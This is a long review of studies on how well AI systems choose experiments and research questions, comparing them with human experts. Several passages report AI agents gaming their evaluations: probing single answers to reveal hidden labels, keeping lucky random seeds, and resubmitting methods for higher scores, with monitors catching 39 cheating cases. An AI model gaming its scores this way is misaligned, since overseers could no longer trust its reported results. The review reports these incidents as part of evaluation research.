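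For the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and gave each a randomly chosen idea on a topic they knew. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI system. The researchers could adjust details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 other experts, who also didn't know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished work.

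| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas clearly higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the projects were carried out, but lower on all four afterwards. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. With only 43 projects, however, chance could explain the AI ideas' lower final scores, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

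Within each group, proposals that scored well didn't reliably turn into papers that scored well. The correlation between a proposal's overall score and its paper's overall score was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement about the AI ideas, it was −0.32, so the ideas that excited reviewers most as proposals tended to score slightly lower as papers.

These correlations are weak evidence that reviewers had no ability to rank individual ideas. With only 19 and 24 ideas, a true correlation of 0.4 could easily produce a result near zero. Noisy ratings weaken the observed correlation further. If the average ratings had a reliability of 0.4 in both rounds, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as only 0.2. The study is much better evidence that reviewers overrated the AI ideas as a group.

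Much of the error came from reviewers of the proposals assuming success. They often wrote that an idea would be exciting if the experiments worked, and gave it credit on that basis. Reviewers of the finished papers could see that a method barely improved on a simple alternative, used far too much computing power or lacked a fair comparison. These weaknesses are unlikely to show in a proposal, because its author hasn't encountered them yet.

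Part of the AI ideas' appeal also came from plans that were never carried out. One AI proposal included a study with native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer called a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project replaced the speakers with an AI judge to save money and time, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for lacking human evaluation. Six of the 24 AI ideas had a human evaluation replaced in this way, compared with none of the 19 human ideas. Even without those six, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas.

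Averaging more reviews reduces the effect of random disagreement among grant reviewers, but it does not reduce an error like this one, which most reviewers share. Asking a hundred more experts to rate the same proposals would probably have made a laboratory more confident in the AI ideas' lead. Better models may now write better proposals than the model in this study did, or only more exciting ones.

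### Which judgements experts make reliably

There is moderate evidence that experts are good at recognising clear flaws. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often.

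That contrast partly reflects how the researchers measured agreement. Two reviewers who rate an application fair and deficient agree that it shouldn't be funded, while two who rate it excellent and good disagree about funding it, even though both pairs differ by one point. When the researchers compared the scores directly, reviewers differed more over the poor applications. A funder that only needs to reject a bad application doesn't need reviewers to agree on how bad it is.

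Experts also seem able to tell whether a project is feasible. Si and colleagues had asked for ideas that one person could finish in three months, and only one of the ideas they handed out proved too vague to carry out. But reviewers may not use this knowledge when they give an idea an overall score. In the first study, the overall score correlated at 0.85 with excitement and only 0.10 with feasibility. A laboratory that wants experts' views on feasibility should therefore ask for them separately and decide in advance how much they will count.

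Experts do worst at ranking good proposals, which a laboratory must do when it has more promising projects than computing time. The laboratory's task is also harder than the one these reviewers faced, because it must choose between fields, such as whether to study deception or power seeking. The reviewers did not have to make that choice, since NIH panels compare applications within one area of medicine, and Si and colleagues had settled on seven topics before anyone wrote a proposal.

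## How well do AI systems choose experiments when the problem and the score are fixed?

When the problem and the score are fixed in advance, the best AI systems now choose experiments at least as well as human experts. Researchers can test this more directly than they can test grant reviewers' judgment, because each choice produces a score within minutes or hours, while citations take years. Because the problem is given, these tests don't measure how well the systems choose problems.

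### Separating taste from coding

An AI system can do well on a research benchmark by choosing good experiments or just by writing good code. TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, separates the two skills by dividing each project between two AI agents. The Researcher, the model under test, decides what to try and describes each experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports back. The Researcher never sees the program, and the Coder isn't told whether its instructions come from a model or a person.

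The Researcher first reads the task and looks at the data. It then describes an experiment, and a monitoring model checks that the description leaves the Coder no research decisions to make. The Coder runs the experiment on a single GPU and returns a score on a validation set. The Researcher uses the score to plan the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed. Its final result is the score of its chosen solution on a separate test set that the Researcher never sees.

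The benchmark has eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar task that they had not used. In it, the Researcher must select 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts clean text in all nine languages. In the published example, the Researcher first asked for an equal share of each language with no filtering, as a baseline for later selections.

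To find out how well people do, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts in the relevant fields, at least two for each task. The experts had the same budget and the same Coder as the models, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task became the standard.

Jaffe and Sherburn compare a model with this standard by asking how much GPU time each needs to reach the same score:

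compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs / GPU hours the model needs

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. Suppose the expert has the lower score after using all 40 hours, and the model first reached that score after 20. The multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If instead the model has the lower score after 40 hours, and the expert passed that score after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

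The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, which is consistent with anything from a slight advantage over the experts to a fourfold one. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks (Opus 5.5 refused one), and a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. The standard was demanding, though, because it compared the model's average over six runs per task with the best human attempt. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

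Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). But the models' final scores, which ignore GPU time used, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout and show no acceleration.

A made-up learning curve shows how the speed multiplier can grow much faster than the final score. Suppose each doubling of GPU time adds 0.1 to the score, and the expert finishes at 1.0 after 40 hours. A model that is always 0.1 ahead of the expert reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2, but it finishes at only 1.1. A model that is always 0.2 ahead has a multiplier of 4 and finishes at 1.2. Recent models may be reaching a good solution much sooner without ending up with a much better one. The trend in the multiplier is more relevant to a laboratory that is short of computing time, while the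 trend in final scores is more relevant to one that needs a method nobody could find before.

Models are still worse than the experts at deciding whether a result means anything, which is one part of experimental taste. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another leading Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, which left it fewer chances to drop an idea halfway.

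More thinking may help. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. It often wrote down a numerical prediction before a result came back and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. With the extra thinking, it was 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement.

Neither the models nor the experts succeeded by inventing anything. An AI system with web access labelled 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was missing from the literature. The better runs mostly combined published techniques. None of the experts' submissions contained an invention either, and 72% of them were also combinations, so the absence of inventions does not by itself show that the models lack imagination. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention to be worthwhile.

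### Predicting the result before running the experiment

A researcher who could predict results perfectly would run only the best experiment. Before TasteVal, the most direct evidence on AI systems' research judgement came from tests of how well they predict results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers that had tested both on the same benchmarks. A pair might be two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. The predictor reads a description of each method, with the results removed, and predicts which one won on more benchmarks.

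Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of methods and gave it a tool for finding related papers. On 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one method published after the model's training data ended, the model was right 77% of the time. They also checked whether it relied on superficial clues, such as which method was newer or which description was longer, and found only slight biases.

Twenty-five specialists in language technology made predictions for 45 of the harder pairs, with five people voting on each. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). That difference could be due to chance, and the specialists spent only about nine minutes on each prediction. The system also reached 63.6% accuracy on the unpublished projects from the second study by Si and colleagues, in which reviewers had struggled to tell which proposals would turn out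 well.

Three studies ran similar tests. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used results from public leaderboards and trained a much smaller model. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) asked models to pick the better of two complete programs for the same task.

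| Study | What the model compares | General-purpose models | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, Si and colleagues | Two methods, over several benchmarks | About 52% (GPT-4.1) | 77% |
| Mule and colleagues | Two methods, on one benchmark | 61.1% (GPT-5) | 77.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Two programs | 61.5% | Not tested |
| *Predict the Reward, Not the World* | Two programs | 53–62% | 79.4% |

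Wen, Si and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, which is probably too harsh. In their study and in the one by Mule and colleagues, the model saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and got credit only if it picked the right method both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, not 50%. A model that scored 52% might have picked the same method both times on 70% of the pairs and been right on about 74% of those.

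The trained models' advantage shrinks on unfamiliar problems. When Mule and colleagues tested their models on other fields, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules, the one that had scored 77.1% scored only 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 71.5% on pairs where neither program had appeared in the model's training data. A predictor trained on a laboratory's past projects would therefore probably do worse on a new agenda, where the laboratory would have the fewest results of its own to go on.

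Newer general-purpose models predict much better. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), AI models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight small machine-learning tasks. Half were meant to improve the score, and half to look sensible but make it worse. Five leading models then predicted the score each change would produce. Opus 5.5 did best. It was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in how much the score changed.

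This level of accuracy is useful for choosing between ideas. If predictions and outcomes both follow a bell curve, the idea the model ranks highest will on average have 70% (the square root of 0.49) of the best idea's advantage over an average one. Among ten ideas, the best would typically be 1.54 standard deviations above average, and the model's top-ranked idea about 1.08.

However, all five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. This doesn't affect how it ranks ideas, but it would mislead a laboratory deciding whether an expected gain justified a long run. Accuracy also varied greatly by task. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 94% of the variation in a task about detecting abusive comments, but only 39% in one about identifying dog breeds. Bansal and colleagues ran each change once, for at most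 15 minutes, so their results may not carry over to large training runs.

They also checked whether models favour their own proposals and found no sign of it. This is reassuring for a laboratory that wants one model to both generate and screen ideas, although a model without this bias can still miss the same flaws when screening ideas as it did when generating them.

Better predictions lead to better research, within limits. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that had 24 hours of GPU time for each of 20 tasks. At every step, the agent generated 15 possible changes to its program but ran only one. A score of 0 was the worst result of any agent, and a score of 1 was the best published result.

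| How the agent chose among the 15 changes | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A language model compared the plans and code | 0.711 |
| The same, after small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Ran all 15 and kept the best, without counting the extra time | 0.748 |

With pilots, the agent achieved 70% of the improvement available from better choices, even though the pilots used some of its time. Both versions matched the 24-hour score of random choice after about 15 hours. But choosing the best of the 15 options every time would have added only 0.064 to the score, because the gain was limited by how good the listed options were.

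### Nine agents and a performance gap

Anthropic researchers have tested automated researchers on alignment problems in two studies. In the first, from April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The strong model had to learn which of two chatbot answers people prefer, using the weak teacher's often mistaken labels. The study measured success as the share of a gap that the student closed:

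performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the weak teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, recovering 0.23 of the gap would give the strong model a score of 64.6%, and recovering 0.97 would give it 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and recovered 0.97. The agents' work added up to 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

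This comparison shows what agents can achieve, but it is a poor measure of whether they choose experiments better than people do. The two researchers were tuning other people's methods, while the agents could invent their own and worked many more hours. The agents could also submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked, which let them learn about the test. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. Others changed their answer to a single question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers disqualified the hacked entries they detected.

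A better test is whether the methods work on other problems and models. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics problems and 0.47 on programming problems, the latter still twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the programming results worse. When Wen and colleagues adapted one of the leading methods to Anthropic's publicly released Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that their adaptation was too simple. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data used to find them, and the original score did not discourage this.

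Human direction made a clear difference in this study. Each of the nine agents began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight than others. A second team of nine without suggestions soon settled on a few similar ideas. It progressed more slowly and ended with a lower score, though still almost three times the human score. The suggestions seem to have helped mainly by getting the agents to try different ideas. With only one team of each kind, it is hard to say how large the benefit would usually be.

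More detailed guidance was harmful. In early trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and agents working from this pool did much worse. Many of the ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and agents that committed to them wasted time. The researchers' own expectations were also unreliable, since agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

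Wen and colleagues conclude that, if only the final score matters, it is debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity. Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas could make up for a lack of taste. This is plausible for this problem, because a training run took less than two hours and a computer could score the result, so 800 hours left room for hundreds of attempts. It is much less plausible for research agendas that take years to try.

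### Starting from a human idea

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), compared agents with people on the alignment failures described earlier, such as deception and sycophancy. It recruited 28 researchers, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures, and paid them for up to eight hours to propose a training method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The study used these ideas in two ways.

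The paper first tested the human ideas unchanged. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took only 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. On three of the seven, no human idea improved the benchmarks without damaging the model's other abilities.

The researchers were at a disadvantage because they had to choose a method from a description of the problem alone, whereas the agents could learn from failed attempts and try again. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison of people and agents.

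They also point out that the agents' score is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it too high on average. Suppose, for illustration, that every method is equally good and noise moves each score by about 3 percentage points. The best of 150 would then appear about 8 points better than it is. There were about four human ideas per failure, and the study averaged three training runs for each, so the best of those would appear only about 2 points better than it is. The agents would seem to lead by about 6 points even though their methods were no better.

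Some agents exploited this deliberately. Monitors caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from these cheating attempts. The agents' top methods beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures, so their improvements were real. However, their lead over the human ideas may be smaller than it looks.

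The second comparison is more relevant to the choice of direction. Chen and colleagues launched 30 new runs that each started from one of the human ideas, and 30 in which the agent chose its own starting point. An agent given a human idea had to implement it faithfully and then try to improve it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents on the same problem five different human ideas didn't help either.

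Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers to find good methods. They add that it doesn't test whether human ideas are useful in general, because all of the agents began by reading a survey of the human literature. The result is also less surprising because the agents could abandon ideas. If an agent can test a method in half an hour and drop it when it fails, a good starting point saves little time over a bad one. The starting point would matter much more if each attempt took months, and this experiment can't show whether agents or experienced researchers would choose a better one.

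Human direction helped in the April study but not in the August one, and several differences between the studies could explain this. People gave vague suggestions in April and specific ones in August. The August agents also used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and shared a literature survey that could have given them some of the variety that the April agents got from people. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time. In August, the variety of the agents' ideas was not related to how well they did, which suggests that having agents pursue different ideas matters less on some problems than on others.

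In the August study, Chen and colleagues also had more success with a model close to release. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce all ten failures at once in an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, which had been through only a small part of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent's best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The agent worked directly on the model it was trying to improve, so its method did not have to transfer from a small model, as the April one did. However, the 65% came from the same audit that the agent was optimising.

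### Choosing the next step in a real project

Benchmark tasks are tidier than everyday research, so Anthropic tested judgement on sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that made no progress for a while. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done.

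Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, won 64%. Both models were tested on the same moments, so this is fair evidence that newer models suggest better next steps.

Anthropic chose moments at which the researcher was known to have gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that models suggest better next steps than people do. As a check, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. If a model wins 64% of comparisons where the researcher went wrong and 20% where the researcher chose well, it would win half of all comparisons only if researchers went wrong in about 68% of their decisions. Anthropic doesn't report the real share, but it would be surprising if skilled researchers went wrong that often.

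The judge also had to guess how the model's suggestion would have turned out, because it could see where the researcher's choice had led but nobody had followed the suggestion. A suggestion can look good in hindsight because it avoids a known mistake, even if it would have led to a different one. The same problem, on a larger scale, makes whole research directions hard to judge. Anthropic could have reduced the guesswork by restarting some sessions and running the model's suggestion, which is feasible when the next step takes an hour.

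### What people had already chosen

In all of these experiments, people chose the problem and the metric before any AI system made a decision, and they usually picked ones that suited the test. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted tasks that a computer could score quickly and with little noise. Chen and colleagues needed failures that already had benchmarks. Anthropic says it chose the April problem because it was "unusually well-suited to automation". So none of these studies can show whether AI systems would have chosen the right problem.

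Jaffe and Sherburn tested how models work without the metric by rewriting four of their tasks. The Researcher was told that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and was given no validation examples to practise on. In almost every run, the model built its own test. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled the hidden test's predicted contents. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the hidden score poorly.

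Without the metric, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, drops of this size could be chance. The experts kept the metric, so the comparison with them is unfair to the models, and people might have lost just as much without it. Still, this is the closest any of these studies comes to the situation of a researcher who must decide what to measure. The models only had to guess a correct metric that already existed, while an alignment researcher who wants to know whether a model is deceptive may have no such metric.

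How much this gap matters depends on whether AI systems are getting better at choosing problems as quickly as at choosing experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their fast trend into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They had to assume that the parts of research taste they hadn't measured, including the choice of problems, improve at the same rate as the part they had. They call the result a naive extrapolation and note that it overstates the pace if the unmeasured parts improve more slowly.

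## How well do AI systems choose which questions to pursue?

AI systems can propose many sound research questions, but there is little evidence that they can reliably pick the best ones. How well they choose questions is also harder to measure than how well they choose experiments, because no computer can score a question. Researchers must use a stand-in for the right answer, such as what experts prefer, how the chosen experiments turned out, or what a field went on to publish. Each stand-in misses part of what makes a question worth pursuing.

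### Agreement with safety researchers

The study closest to alignment research used experts' preferences. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for short AI safety projects in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence, with four researchers rating each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

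At first, when one of the researchers preferred one proposal to another, colleagues with a preference shared it only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The table shows how agreement changed with confidence and discussion, comparing each researcher with the two colleagues who had discussed the same proposals separately.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
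|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion raised agreement only among researchers who were strongly confident afterwards. To check whether it had merely averaged out random errors, Baig and colleagues averaged the partners' original scores. This gave only 57% agreement, so the conversations probably added something. In 17% of the disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, both of which discussion can fix. But the 68% agreement figure comes from only 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 percentage points.

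Other disagreements were harder to resolve. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations, for instance about how future AI systems would behave. In another 21% they put different weights on importance, novelty and the chance of finishing the work.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time, though the estimate could have been anywhere from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs they dropped to meet the limit.

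The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. The other models' scores were not significantly different from guessing, but there were so few pairs that each score is uncertain by about 10 points.

A perfect judge would not score 100% on this test, because the labels contain mistakes. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and every researcher independently picks it with the same probability *a*. Two researchers then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

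*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.77, so *a* ≈ 0.87

Under these assumptions, a perfect judge would match 87% of the labels, and a model that matched 60% would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time. Fable 5 would still be well behind the researchers.

In 18 of the pairs, both proposals responded to the same question. When models could see that question, they tended to favour whichever proposal answered it more directly, despite instructions not to. This explains some of Fable 5's errors. On these pairs, it matched only 31% of the labels when it could see the question, compared with 47% when it could not.

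In the other 74 pairs, the proposals responded to different questions, which is more like choosing a direction. Fable 5 matched 69% of these labels with the questions shown and 61% with them hidden, compared with an estimated 76% for researchers. The gap between 69% and 76% could easily be chance. However, Baig and colleagues derived these labels by comparing scores that researchers had given each proposal alongside others on its own question, so no researcher had chosen directly between the two proposals in a pair.

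The models also seem to judge proposals by different criteria from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated strongly with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' labels (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated better with the labels (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with their own preferences. So the models can apparently identify the novelty that researchers reward but give it almost no weight, which is a mistake only if the researchers were right to reward it.

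### What filtering for agreement removes

The scores in every pair are at least two points apart, so no pair contains two proposals that the labelling researcher rated 4 or 5. The benchmark therefore leaves out comparisons between two good proposals, which grant reviewers find hardest. Baig and colleagues could not have tested such comparisons with these researchers, whose unfiltered preferences agreed only slightly more often than chance.

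Filtering probably also removes many disputes about what matters. If two researchers disagree about whether future models will hide their goals, both may be less confident about a project that depends on the answer. Dropping such projects makes the labels more reliable but leaves easier questions.

One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model could do fairly well by learning one person's taste. When Baig and colleagues showed models past ratings, some took this approach. One model inferred that a particular researcher marked down projects that relied on synthetic data, and used that to predict the next score.

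Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. In the second study by Si and colleagues, reviewers as a group overrated the AI-written ideas, and a benchmark built from their preferences would have rewarded models for the same error. A small example from December 2025 also shows how uncertain expert judgement is. Baig and colleagues chose what they considered the two best of 40 proposals written by an earlier AI system and entered them in a real selection round without revealing their source. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

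Expert preference can also be measured by what researchers want to do next. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) collected the future work recommended by the researchers behind 19 machine-learning papers. It paired each direction with a plausible one from a similar paper, making 80 pairs, and showed each pair to eight models in both orders. The models chose the researchers' own direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs and the alternative both times in 15.0% to 36.2%. Random answers would give 25% for each.

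Agreement with a paper's authors is an imperfect measure of how well a model chooses research directions. A rule that always picked the direction most similar to the rest of the paper would have scored 80%, higher than any of the models. Authors may also recommend work they don't intend to do, and the borrowed alternative could be the better idea. Trehan and Chopra therefore treat a consistent choice of the alternative as a preference, not an error. Ten people who tried some of the same pairs chose the authors' direction only 61.1% of the time.

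Models share some of these preferences. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently chose the alternative. Many of these choices replaced work on data or infrastructure with work on methods, or replaced a new method with a test of whether the existing one scales or generalises. This fits Tang and Yang's finding that using several models adds little variety.

### A bias towards approval

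A laboratory would want to know whether a proposal's experiments could answer its question before asking whether the proposal is the best available. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can judge this. They used a language model to reduce each of a set of papers submitted to a leading AI conference to a hypothesis and an experimental plan, without results. They kept 1,099 papers that reviewers had rated clearly high or clearly low for soundness.

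On average, twelve models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. When instructed to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 36.2% of the sound proposals and 19.9% of the unsound ones. GPT-5.4, which had done best under the ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal under the stricter ones.

Approval under either set of instructions is weak evidence that a proposal is sound. If half of a laboratory's proposals are sound, approval under the ordinary instructions raises the chance that a proposal is sound from 50% to 55%. Approval under the strict instructions raises it to 65%, but those instructions also reject almost two-thirds of the sound proposals. Applied to the million alignment ideas that Leike imagined, a filter that approved 74% of the bad ones would leave about 740,000 to test.

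The conference reviewers had seen the full papers, so some of their low marks may have reflected disappointing results that no one could have known from the proposal. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that the researchers considered unsound. But only one researcher judged each proposal, so it is unclear how often a second would have agreed.

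The models noticed serious flaws. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It had trouble with subtler problems, such as an unfair comparison. Stronger models have come out since this study and may do better.

A well-designed experiment can answer a question that nobody needs answered, so soundness is only a minimum requirement. But an automated researcher that approves most of its own flawed plans will spend computing time on them and produce finished results that look like progress until somebody examines the design.

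### Experiments that agents chose for themselves

Outcomes seem a better measure of research choices than opinions, but usually only the chosen project has an outcome. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoided this problem by having an AI system attempt every experiment that an agent proposed, including those the agent ranked last.

Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language technology, with their code. Each model worked on each paper twice, once alone and once as a team of copies. Each time, it proposed five small experiments to test whether a direction deserved a larger study, predicted whether each experiment would pass a threshold, and ranked the five. A separate AI system then had up to 45 minutes on one GPU to run each experiment, and three AI auditors judged the results.

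Of the 415 experiments, the auditors and two further AI judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Of all completed experiments, 66% built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims and 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models made eight attempts in all, working alone and in teams, and they listed the same check of a correctness argument first every time.

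An agent's favourite experiment was also the auditors' most valued one in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for picking one of the five at random. But picking whichever experiment the agent had written down first did almost as well. The agents' favourites matched the auditors' choice 3 percentage points more often than that, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 15.

The agents may still have judgement. A researcher who lists five ideas may well start with the best, so the order of writing could already reflect the agents' taste. The evidence that it does is weak, though. The experiments that agents wrote first were more often obvious follow-ups (61%, compared with 35% for those they wrote last), and the agents' first choices were sound, valuable and new no more often than random picks. The agents also seemed to prefer experiments likely to work. Their first choices passed their thresholds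 47% of the time, compared with 29% for their last choices.

Choosing experiments because they are likely to pass can be a poor way to find valuable ones, since a predictable result adds little information. When a sound experiment did not pass its threshold, reviewers still found the evidence informative half the time, mostly because it counted against the hypothesis.

The agents' predictions were moderately good. Kanke measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, while predicting the average pass rate every time would have scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five descriptions, predicted about as well as the agent that had searched the literature and designed the experiments. A laboratory can therefore use a second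 copy to check an agent's forecasts without repeating its reading. The result also means that the agent's extra work did not measurably improve its predictions of which experiments would succeed.

All the labels in this study came from models. Two of the three auditors were models that had also proposed and run experiments, and all three saw the results before judging value. The auditors ranked obvious follow-ups higher, as the agents did. If AI systems share a bias toward obvious next steps, the 38% overstates how well the agents chose, and the auditors may have underrated some of the most original experiments. The study also included no human researchers, so it can't show whether people would have ranked their own ideas any better.

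### Matching what a field does next

A third method compares proposals with what researchers went on to do, rather than asking for anyone's opinion of them. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four research areas, including automated research itself, and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared these with papers that people published in 2026.

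The comparison covered each proposal's citations and the elements of its idea, including the problem, the approach and the research plan. Zhong and colleagues also measured how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another, which they call the human level. On average, the agents reached about 26% of the human level for citations and 18% for ideas. The human level for ideas was low, since the 2026 papers shared only 11% to 14% of their idea elements, with rarer elements given more weight.

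Agents matched the human papers on problems much more often than on approaches. Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents struggle mainly with turning a recognised problem into a concrete approach, and less with finding the right directions. Their figures support this only when somebody assigns the directions, which makes the conclusion less reassuring for a laboratory worried about agenda steering. In one comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote as many proposals on automated research as there were human papers. The human papers covered 200 different tasks, while the proposals covered 36 when the agents chose freely, 125 when the researchers gave each agent a topic, and 192 when agents with assigned topics could also read each other's proposals.

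The agents therefore worked on many problems only when somebody spread them out. This fits the study by Wen and colleagues, in which different starting suggestions helped a team of agents avoid settling on the same ideas.

The comparison may understate the agents' ability for two reasons. The 2026 papers could draw on events and early publications from that year, while the agents saw nothing after 2025, and none of the six models was among the strongest available. Generating more proposals didn't close the gap, though. When Zhong and colleagues increased some groups from 300 proposals to as many as the field had papers, the matching scores rose slowly and levelled off.

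Some researchers have tested models' judgment by asking them to predict how published work was received. *TastyBench* had models compare the core ideas of 38 reinforcement learning papers and predict which had gathered citations fastest. Three leading models from 2025 all did poorly with every wording the researchers tried, and longer descriptions of the methods didn't help much.

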